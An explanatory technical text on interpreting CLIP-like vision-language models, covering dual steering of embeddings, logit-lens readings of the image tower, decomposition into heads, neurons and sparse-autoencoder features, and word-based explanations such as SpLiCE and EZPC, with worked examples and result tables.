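A language model with three possible next words shows the difference. The words come from the paper, but the numbers here are invented. Suppose the vectors for "father", "mother" and "friend" are (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). After "He is my", the words start with probabilities of 90, 0.1 and 9.9 per cent. The exact probe for gender is the vector for "mother" minus the vector for "father", which is (2, 0). The table compares the two methods when "mother" has 50 per cent and 99 per cent of the combined probability of "father" and "mother".

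| | Father | Mother | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Euclidean, equal odds | 18.9 | 18.9 | 62.3 |
| Dual, equal odds | 45.05 | 45.05 | 9.9 |
| Euclidean, 99 per cent "mother" | 0.8 | 74.5 | 24.7 |
| Dual, 99 per cent "mother" | 0.9 | 89.2 | 9.9 |

Euclidean steering reaches equal odds by lowering the score of "father" by 3.4 and raising the score of "mother" by the same amount. The score of "friend" doesn't change, but "father" has lost most of its probability and "mother" started from very little, so "friend" becomes the most likely word. Dual steering moves the average vector directly from "father" towards "mother", which transfers probability between those two words and leaves "friend" at 9.9 per cent.

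The causal inner product would not help here. With the three words weighted equally, its intervention vector is (3, 0), which points in the same direction as Euclidean steering. The causal inner product controls log-odds, an approach the 2026 paper criticises because keeping selected log-odds constant doesn't keep the probabilities constant.

### What the theorem requires

Park and colleagues prove that dual steering changes the target concept with the least possible disturbance to everything else. They measure disturbance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same. The theorem has three premises:

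1. The probe gives the exact log-odds of the concept, β·λ + b, for every vector λ.
2. Among all vectors with the desired probe value, at least one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting distribution.
3. At the starting vector and at all vectors with the desired probe value, the concept has the same odds in every pair of candidates that differ only in that concept. For cat to dog, the odds of "dog with bicycle" over "cat with bicycle" must equal the odds of "dog" over "cat".

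For a fixed starting vector λ₀, the divergence equals A(λ) − φ(λ₀)·λ plus a constant, where A is the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The gradient of A is φ(λ), so the gradient of the divergence is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). Where the divergence is smallest on the plane β·λ = c, this gradient must be perpendicular to the plane and therefore parallel to β, which gives the dual steering formula.

Under the third premise, the divergence splits into a part for the target concept and a part for everything else. The first part is the same for all vectors with the same probe value, so among them, the vector that minimises the total divergence also minimises the disturbance to everything else. Some disturbance may remain, because a real vocabulary has far more candidates than the three-word example.

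For images, the third premise is very strict. Let δ₁ be the difference between the embeddings of the dog and cat pictures, and δ₂ the same difference when both pictures also contain a bicycle. Equal odds require λ·(δ₁ − δ₂) = 0 for every λ on the plane. If the plane doesn't pass through the origin, its vectors span the whole space, so δ₁ and δ₂ must be equal. The theorem therefore assumes that changing a cat to a dog moves every picture's embedding by the same vector. Uselis and colleagues found that released image encoders are only partly additive.

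### Calculating the steps

A dual coordinate is an average of candidate vectors, so it cannot leave the region that they enclose. Park and colleagues therefore take small steps Δλ in the original space and solve

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ

for a small ε. The covariance matrix weights each candidate by its current probability, and the method recomputes it after every step. When all candidates are equally likely, the step has the same direction as the causal inner product's intervention vector for β. As the probabilities become less even, the two methods can diverge.

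If the model assigns almost all the probability to one picture, the weighted covariance is close to zero and the equation may have no solution. The researchers therefore add 0.005 to each diagonal entry of the covariance. The first steps then spread the probability over more pictures, until the covariance includes variation in the target concept.

For CLIP, dual steering determines how much weight each candidate gets, but a user still has to choose the candidates. If the modality gap is a constant offset, it does not affect the steering path, because shifting every image embedding equally changes neither the probabilities nor the covariance.

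### The MetaCLIP-2 experiments

The vocabulary consisted of COCO photographs and artificial pictures of coloured shapes. The COCO captions combined objects with 15 phrasings, such as "a photo of", and the shape captions used 13. In the main tests, each description had two pictures, and steering stopped when the target concept reached a probability of 0.9999 within its pairs.

In the illustrated example, the team steered "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog. Partway through Euclidean steering, the most likely result was a picture containing both a cat and a dog, the counterpart of "friend" in the three-word example. Dual steering moved probability from the pictures of a cat, with and without a bicycle, to the corresponding pictures of a dog.

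The main tests covered changes such as yellow to green and carrot to broccoli. The team measured the total probability of the paired pictures, the KL divergence of everything other than the target concept, and changes in the ranking. Dual steering preserved the other concepts better on all three measures. The paper plots averages over the test captions and doesn't give a single number for the size of the advantage.

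Much of the difference depends on how the researchers obtained the steering vector. They computed one vector by subtracting the average starting caption from the average target caption, and another by doing the same subtraction in dual coordinates, which are averages of images. With the first vector, Euclidean steering often preserved the other concepts well, though their ranking could still change. This fits the distinction between measuring a concept and steering it. A difference between captions describes how captions change, so it makes sense to add it to a caption, while a difference between images is better suited to measuring captions.

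The first premise failed too. At the same probe value, captions steered by the dual method usually had a lower probability of the target concept than real captions did, so the probes didn't measure the concept exactly. Dual steering still did better, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend on fully meeting the theorem's conditions.

These experiments steer only captions, but replacing "cat" with "dog" in the text would usually be easier. Steering would be more useful for images, because photographs are harder to edit. The mathematics is the same with captions as the vocabulary, but users would have to choose which captions to include, and a caption such as "a cat and a dog" could gain probability during steering from cat to dog, as the picture did.

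## Reading the inside of the image encoder with text directions

If captions act as an output matrix for CLIP's finished image embeddings, researchers can also try them on the vectors inside the image tower. The idea comes from the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. The lens takes a hidden state a from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, write it as

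lens(a) = softmax( W_U norm(a) )

The result is a probability for every token, as if the network had ended at that layer.

The CLIP version starts from the class token's vector h after some layer of the image tower. It applies the final layer normalisation (LN) and the image projection W, then compares the result with a caption embedding y:

lens(h, y) = cosine( W·LN(h), y )

The user chooses the captions, so a concept that no caption mentions gets no label. CLIP's training also supports such readings less than a language model's training does. A language model learns to predict a token at every position of a text, whereas CLIP's training applies W only to the class token after the last layer. The loss therefore doesn't require a patch vector, or a class token from an earlier layer, to be meaningful when projected with W.

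### What the projection hides

In ViT-L/14, W discards at least 256 of the image tower's 1,024 dimensions. The directions it maps to zero form its null space. For example, if a state has three numbers and W keeps only the first two, the states (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 5) have the same cosine with every caption.

This makes no difference to the model's scores after the last layer, but it can in a middle layer. If the next layer adds the third number to the first, the two states become (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (5.6, 0.8, 5), and their embeddings, scaled to length 1, are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.99, 0.14). The lens gave the same reading for both original states, although they lead to different outputs. So an intermediate state that no caption fits may still hold information that later layers use.

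Layer normalisation complicates this slightly because it divides the vector by the spread of all 1,024 entries, including the hidden part. It then adds a learned constant, so the division changes the size of the vector relative to that constant. Without the constant, the division would have no effect on the final embedding, because CLIP scales it to length 1.

### Dividing an embedding among heads and patches

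A lens reading adds up everything that the layers have written so far. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, separate this total into its parts. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, the final embedding before scaling is

W h = W h₀ + Σₗ W·attentionₗ + Σₗ W·MLPₗ

where h₀ is the class token's starting vector, and the sums run over what each layer's attention step and small network (the MLP) added to the class token. These terms are the layers' direct contributions.

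To find out which contributions matter in three OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP, the team replaced selected contributions with their averages over ImageNet images, so that they no longer depended on the picture. Averaging all the MLP contributions lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent in ViT-L/14. Averaging the attention contributions of all but the last four layers also changed little, but averaging those four as well lowered accuracy drastically. The early layers and the MLPs still matter because they supply the vectors that the late attention layers process, and the experiment left those vectors unchanged.

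An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives the class token a weighted sum over all positions in the image, so its output also splits up:

c(i, l, h) = αᵢ W V zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the vector at position i, αᵢ is the head's attention weight for that position, and V is the head's matrix. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 positions, so there are 98,688 terms. Every term is a vector in the joint space, so its inner product with a caption embedding is its contribution to the caption's score, up to the common scaling. Summing the terms over positions gives one head's contribution, and summing them over layers and heads gives one patch's contribution.

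The final layer normalisation is not linear, because it subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries and divides by their spread σ. Gandelsman and colleagues record μ and σ while the model processes the image, then treat them as constants. They multiply W by the factor containing 1/σ and divide the leftover constant equally among the terms. The terms then add up exactly to that image's embedding. But σ depends on the whole vector, so each term's size depends partly on the others. Dividing the constant equally is also only a convention.

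### Labelling heads with sentences

The team's algorithm, TextSpan, looks for a short list of sentences that accounts for most of the variation in a head's output. It works as follows:

1. Collect the head's contributions for many images, and project the embeddings of the candidate sentences into the space that these contributions span.
2. Compute the inner product of every sentence with every contribution, and choose the sentence whose inner products vary most across images.
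3. Remove that sentence's direction from all the contributions and all the remaining sentences.
4. Repeat until the list has the required length.

Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the candidates are "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.96, 0.28) and "striped" at (0.6, 0.8). The variances along these directions are 4.5, 4.19 and 1.94, so the algorithm chooses "red". It then removes the first coordinate, which leaves "crimson" at (0, 0.28) and "striped" at (0, 0.8), with variances of 0.04 and 0.32. The second choice is "striped", although the variance for "crimson" was almost as high as for "red" in the first round. Removing the chosen direction keeps synonyms off the list but changes what the later labels mean. "Striped" now stands for the direction (0, 1), which is 37 degrees from the original embedding of "striped".

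TextSpan uses variance, so it ignores any constant offset in a head's output, including the head's share of the modality gap. The labels show only which of the available sentences best account for the variation in a head's output, so the head's direction may differ from the direction of the caption that labels it.

The candidates were 3,498 general image descriptions written by ChatGPT. When each of the 64 heads in the last four layers was restricted to the directions of 60 sentences, and everything else was replaced by averages, ViT-L/14 still reached 72.77 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. Each of the 16 heads in a layer works with 1,024/16 = 64 numbers, so its output can vary in only about 64 dimensions, and almost any 60 independent directions would cover most of them. The reduction is therefore much smaller than the paper's description of it, from 768 dimensions to 60 per head. The comparison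 between candidate lists is better evidence for the labels, because ChatGPT's sentences preserved more accuracy than common words or random vectors at every list length tested.

Some heads had labels with a single theme. One head's top five sentences all described colour or tone, such as "A charcoal gray color" and "Sepia-toned photograph". Other heads' labels were mostly about shapes, letters, numbers of objects or places. Many heads had no obvious theme, such as one whose list included Bora Bora, a preschool teacher and a breeze. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads may have no coherent role, or may have a role that appears only in combination with other heads or that no candidate sentence describes. The candidate list may also exaggerate some roles, because the team noticed patterns such as colours and letters and then asked ChatGPT for more sentences about them.

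An intervention tests the labels more directly. In the Waterbirds dataset, land or water backgrounds mislead CLIP about the bird. For each head whose label concerns a place, the intervention replaces the head's contribution with an average. The table gives per cent accuracy on the combination of bird and background where accuracy is lowest. The random control is the best of five trials, each of which replaces the contributions of ten randomly chosen heads.

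| Contributions replaced | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Random heads | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Place heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

The place heads did better than the random heads in all three models. But averaging random heads also helped considerably in two of them, so the labels explain only part of the improvement there.

In a second test, the team used the contributions of single patches to locate objects. They computed each patch's share of the score for an object's name, subtracted its average share over all ImageNet class names to remove what all captions have in common, and marked the patches with high shares as the object. On 4,276 images with hand-drawn outlines, this labelled 75.2 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3 per cent for the best earlier method on this measure. The algebra didn't guarantee this result, because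 by the last layers a patch vector could contain information from anywhere in the picture.

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six CLIP models and used ChatGPT, given five hand-labelled examples, to name each head's property. Its entanglement score is lower when heads have more distinct roles. The two L/14 models scored 0.34 and 0.36, and the four smaller models scored 0.44 to 0.54.

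### Neurons that act through later heads

Direct contributions say little about the neurons in the MLPs, since almost all of the MLPs' influence passes through later layers. The obvious alternative is to switch neurons off and observe the output, but other neurons often encode the same concept and make up for the loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore follow one particular route, from a neuron through the later attention heads to the output. If a neuron has activation pᵢ at position i and writes along the vector w, its second-order effect is

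φ = Σ pᵢ αᵢ W V w

summed over all positions and all heads in later layers. The attention weights αᵢ and activations pᵢ depend on the image, but the vectors W V w don't.

The team averaged the effects of all neurons in layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and measured ImageNet accuracy. (Yi and colleagues measured 63.3 per cent for the intact model.)

| Effect averaged | Accuracy afterwards | Variance along one direction |
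|---|---|---|
| Second-order effect only | 29.6 | 48.2 |
| Indirect effect (later layers respond) | 52.3 | 11.0 |

Accuracy fell much further when later layers could not compensate. The second-order effect therefore measures how much neurons contribute to the output by this route, which is more than the model loses when they fail.

Each neuron's effect mattered for fewer than 2 per cent of images, and replacing it with a multiple of a single direction, plus a constant, barely changed accuracy. The researchers then wrote each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings. With 128 texts per neuron, the sums preserved nearly all the accuracy. This is weak evidence that the individual words describe the neuron, because 128 vectors chosen from about 30,000 can approximate most directions in 512 dimensions. The most heavily weighted words were often a strange mixture, such as "motorhome",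 "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet" for one neuron.

These mixtures predicted mistakes. To make CLIP confuse dogs with deer, the team took words from the neurons that most affect the choice between the two, wrote picture descriptions with them, and had an image generator draw dogs in those settings. CLIP classified 22.7% of the pictures as deer, compared with 0.3% when the words came from random neurons and 3.3% when they came from the texts most similar to the difference between the two class names. For four other pairs of classes, the method succeeded 5% to 8% of the time, and some of its advantages over the alternatives were within the variation between runs. The analysis also leaves out how neurons change the attention weights.

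### What the lens misses about a feature

A feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can replace the head or neuron as the unit of analysis. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 30,000 features on the class token's vector after the last layer, just before the final normalisation and projection. They applied the logit lens to each feature's direction and compared the result with captions. Each pair of feature and caption gets one score, which is the same for every image and is computed as if no other feature were active.

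To measure a feature's effect in a particular image, they multiply its activation by the gradient of the caption's cosine. The formula is easier to follow without layer normalisation. Let x be the projected embedding before scaling, v the projected feature, a its activation, and s the cosine of x with the caption y. Then

a ∂s/∂a = a (‖v‖/‖x‖) [ cos(v, y) − s cos(v, x) ]

The first cosine in the brackets is the lens reading. The second term arises because a feature also changes the embedding's length, which CLIP divides out.

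Suppose an embedding at (3, 4) consists of feature A along (1, 0) with activation 3 and feature B along (0, 1) with activation 4. The caption points along (1, 0), so its cosine with the embedding is 0.6.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Lens reading | 1 | 0 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| True effect (cosine with the feature minus cosine without it) | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The lens reading for feature B is zero, even though removing B would raise the caption's cosine from 0.6 to 1. The gradient estimates this increase almost exactly, but it underestimates the effect of removing feature A because it extrapolates from a small change.

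The correction matters less for choosing between captions, because the new length divides both captions' scores equally. Removing a feature changes x·(y − y′) by exactly a v·(y − y′), so activation times lens reading is enough to calculate which caption scores higher, apart from the effects of layer normalisation. Dreyer and colleagues tested the methods on the cosine of a single class name, where length matters. They removed features in order of estimated importance from embeddings of 5,000 ImageNet pictures, and also started with no features and added them back. The gradient method produced the largest drops and the fastest recoveries. Multiplying the lens reading by the activation improved on the plain lens for removal, but didn't match the gradient method.

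The team named each feature by averaging the embeddings of its most activating pictures in another model, MobileCLIP-S2, and choosing the closest class name. This avoids comparing the feature's direction with text, and a constant gap between image and text embeddings cannot affect the choice. To find errors, they recorded how important each feature normally is for a class's own training pictures. They then looked at pictures from other classes that scored highly for the class name, and flagged any feature that was far more important there than usual. Checking the flagged features by eye revealed more than 220 failures, including confusions between the two meanings of "crane" and objects that scored highly because of writing in the picture. Classifiers trained on image embeddings handled ambiguous words and writing better than captions did, but relied more on incidental details of the training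 photographs.

In a model for skin lesions, two of the most influential features responded to red or pink backgrounds. When the team added red to the test images, the share of melanomas found by a classifier trained on the embeddings fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent. This confirmed that redness affected the classifier, as the feature labels had indicated.

### Describing the final embedding in words

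Other methods describe only the final embedding, not the layers that produce it. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, write an image embedding as a sum of a few word embeddings. Their vocabulary has the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in LAION-400M's captions, with near-duplicates removed. Each direction is already named by its word or phrase, unlike an SAE's features.

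An image embedding lies on one side of the modality gap and all the words lie on the other, so no sum of words with positive weights can reach it. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the mean COCO image embedding from the image and the mean vocabulary embedding from every word, and scales the results to length 1. With z for the centred image and the centred words as the columns of C, it then finds the weights w that minimise

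‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σⱼ wⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

The penalty λ keeps most weights at zero, which leaves 5 to 20 words per image. The researchers exclude negative weights because few concepts have a meaningful opposite. To return to CLIP's space, they add the image mean back and rescale. Skipping the centring made the results worse on every measure they tried. The COCO mean is only approximately right for other datasets because the gap varies between them, so the chosen words also have to account for the difference.

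To check that embeddings add up in this way, Bhalla and colleagues put two pictures into one collage and fitted its embedding with a weighted sum of the two originals. The weights were close to one half each, and the fitted sum had a cosine of about 0.76 with the collage's embedding. That cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of CLIP's image embeddings resemble one another. If three unrelated pictures have pairwise cosines of 0.47, as in OpenAI's model, the best weighted sum of two has a cosine of 0.55 with the third.

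SpLiCE preserves much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, but its reconstructions are often no closer to the original embeddings than those from a random vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the missing part is mostly non-semantic noise. Zero-shot accuracy can't show this, because it depends only on the parts of an embedding that affect its similarity to the class captions. Probes trained on CLIP's full embeddings can recover category information that the captions can't, so some of what SpLiCE leaves out may be meaningful.

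Three other checks provide evidence for the words themselves. The words matched human-written COCO captions better than those from a version with negative weights. Setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in portraits lowered zero-shot accuracy on glasses from 88 to 69 per cent, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97 to 96 per cent. "Lilac flowers" was among the main words for ImageNet's monarch butterflies, and a manual count found purple flowers in nearly half of that class's validation pictures.

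*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* replaces the search for words with a single learned matrix, in a method called EZPC. Its columns a₁, a₂ and so on start as the text embeddings of several thousand phrases, such as "has feathers". The score of image x with class name y becomes

Σⱼ (x·aⱼ)(y·aⱼ) = xᵀAAᵀy

and each term is the contribution of one concept. Training balances two aims: the columns should stay near their phrases, and the class probabilities should stay near CLIP's. The contributions explain EZPC's own decisions exactly. They explain CLIP's only in so far as xᵀAAᵀy gives the same results as xᵀy.

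EZPC's formula doesn't centre the embeddings. Every image embedding contains the mean image embedding m, so each contribution includes the term (m·aⱼ)(y·aⱼ), which is the same for every picture. This may be one reason the explanations for pictures of the sea include "a hammock" and "a paddleboard" when neither is visible.

The table gives results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Each figure is the harmonic mean, in per cent, of accuracy on the classes used to train the matrix and accuracy on held-out classes.

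| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB (birds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 40.8 | 47.4 | 53.0 |
| EZPC | 40.3 | 46.5 | 48.1 |
| SpLiCE | 27.0 | 7.0 | 30.0 |

The comparison favours EZPC because EZPC trains on images from each dataset and uses concepts written for its classes, while SpLiCE uses one general vocabulary and no training. Bhalla and colleagues had noticed that many animal species can't be described in one or two words.

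Accuracy is again a poor test of the labels. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, giving more weight to CLIP's probabilities raised EZPC's accuracy to CLIP's level, but unrelated phrases began to appear among the top concepts, presumably because the columns had moved away from the phrases that named them. A more direct check, limited to one species and two phrases, used patch vectors from pictures of the indigo bunting, a blue bird. The strongest response to "a blue gray body" fell on the bird in 96.7 per cent of pictures, compared with 1.7 per cent for "a red face".

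### Other vision models in CLIP's space

Text can also label models that have no text encoder, if a linear map carries their embeddings into CLIP's space. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, fit such maps for two image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG19. They embed the same pictures with the classifier and with CLIP's image encoder, then choose the matrix M and offset d that minimise the average of

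‖M z + d − x‖²

where z is the classifier's embedding of a picture and x is CLIP's. No captions enter the fit. For each concept they average the embeddings of several captions, and they centre images and concepts separately, as SpLiCE does. A second map leads back to the classifier, so they can erase a concept and see whether the prediction changes. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep a prediction, such as "harbour" for a ship, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it.

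*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* combines this idea with the division into heads. A linear map of a sum is the sum of the mapped parts, so each component of another vision transformer can be mapped to its own vector in CLIP's space and labeled with text.

A good fit doesn't guarantee correct labels. Suppose a classifier detects grass but not cows, and every cow in the pictures used for fitting stands on grass. Least squares will then map the classifier's grass direction partly towards CLIP's "cow" direction, and the label "cow" will reflect what the pictures contain even though the classifier doesn't detect cows. Testing with pictures of cows on a beach would reveal the mistake. So would erasing the "cow" direction and finding that predictions change for empty meadows.

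### The text tower and attention pooling

The division into layers, heads and positions relies on three properties of CLIP's image tower: layers add their outputs to a running sum, the model reads only one position after the last layer, and the final projection is linear. The text tower shares all three, with the end-of-text token in place of the class token, so the same algebra divides a caption's embedding among heads and tokens. In ViT-L/14 the text projection maps 768 numbers to 768, so it need not discard any dimensions.

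In the text tower, the natural labels for a head would be images, because scores compare captions with images. Labelling the head with other captions would show how it separates texts, including differences that hardly affect any image's score. A token's contribution also can't be credited to its word alone, since each position has already taken in information from earlier ones. The findings about late attention layers and specialised heads come from measurements on image towers, and the algebra gives no reason to expect the same pattern in text.

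SigLIP's image tower pools its patch vectors with an attention step, followed by a small non-linear network. With the attention weights held fixed, the attention step's output is still a sum over patches, and each patch's vector is a sum over layers. But every contribution passes through one more set of attention heads, as a neuron's second-order effect does in CLIP, and the non-linear network's output can't be split into a separate term for each contribution. A logit lens for a middle layer would have to apply the pooling step to all of that layer's patch vectors, even though the step was trained only on the last layer's.

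Methods that use only the final embedding avoid these difficulties. EZPC works unchanged on a large SigLIP model and scores 87.8 per cent on the ImageNet subset, compared with 88.0 per cent for SigLIP itself.
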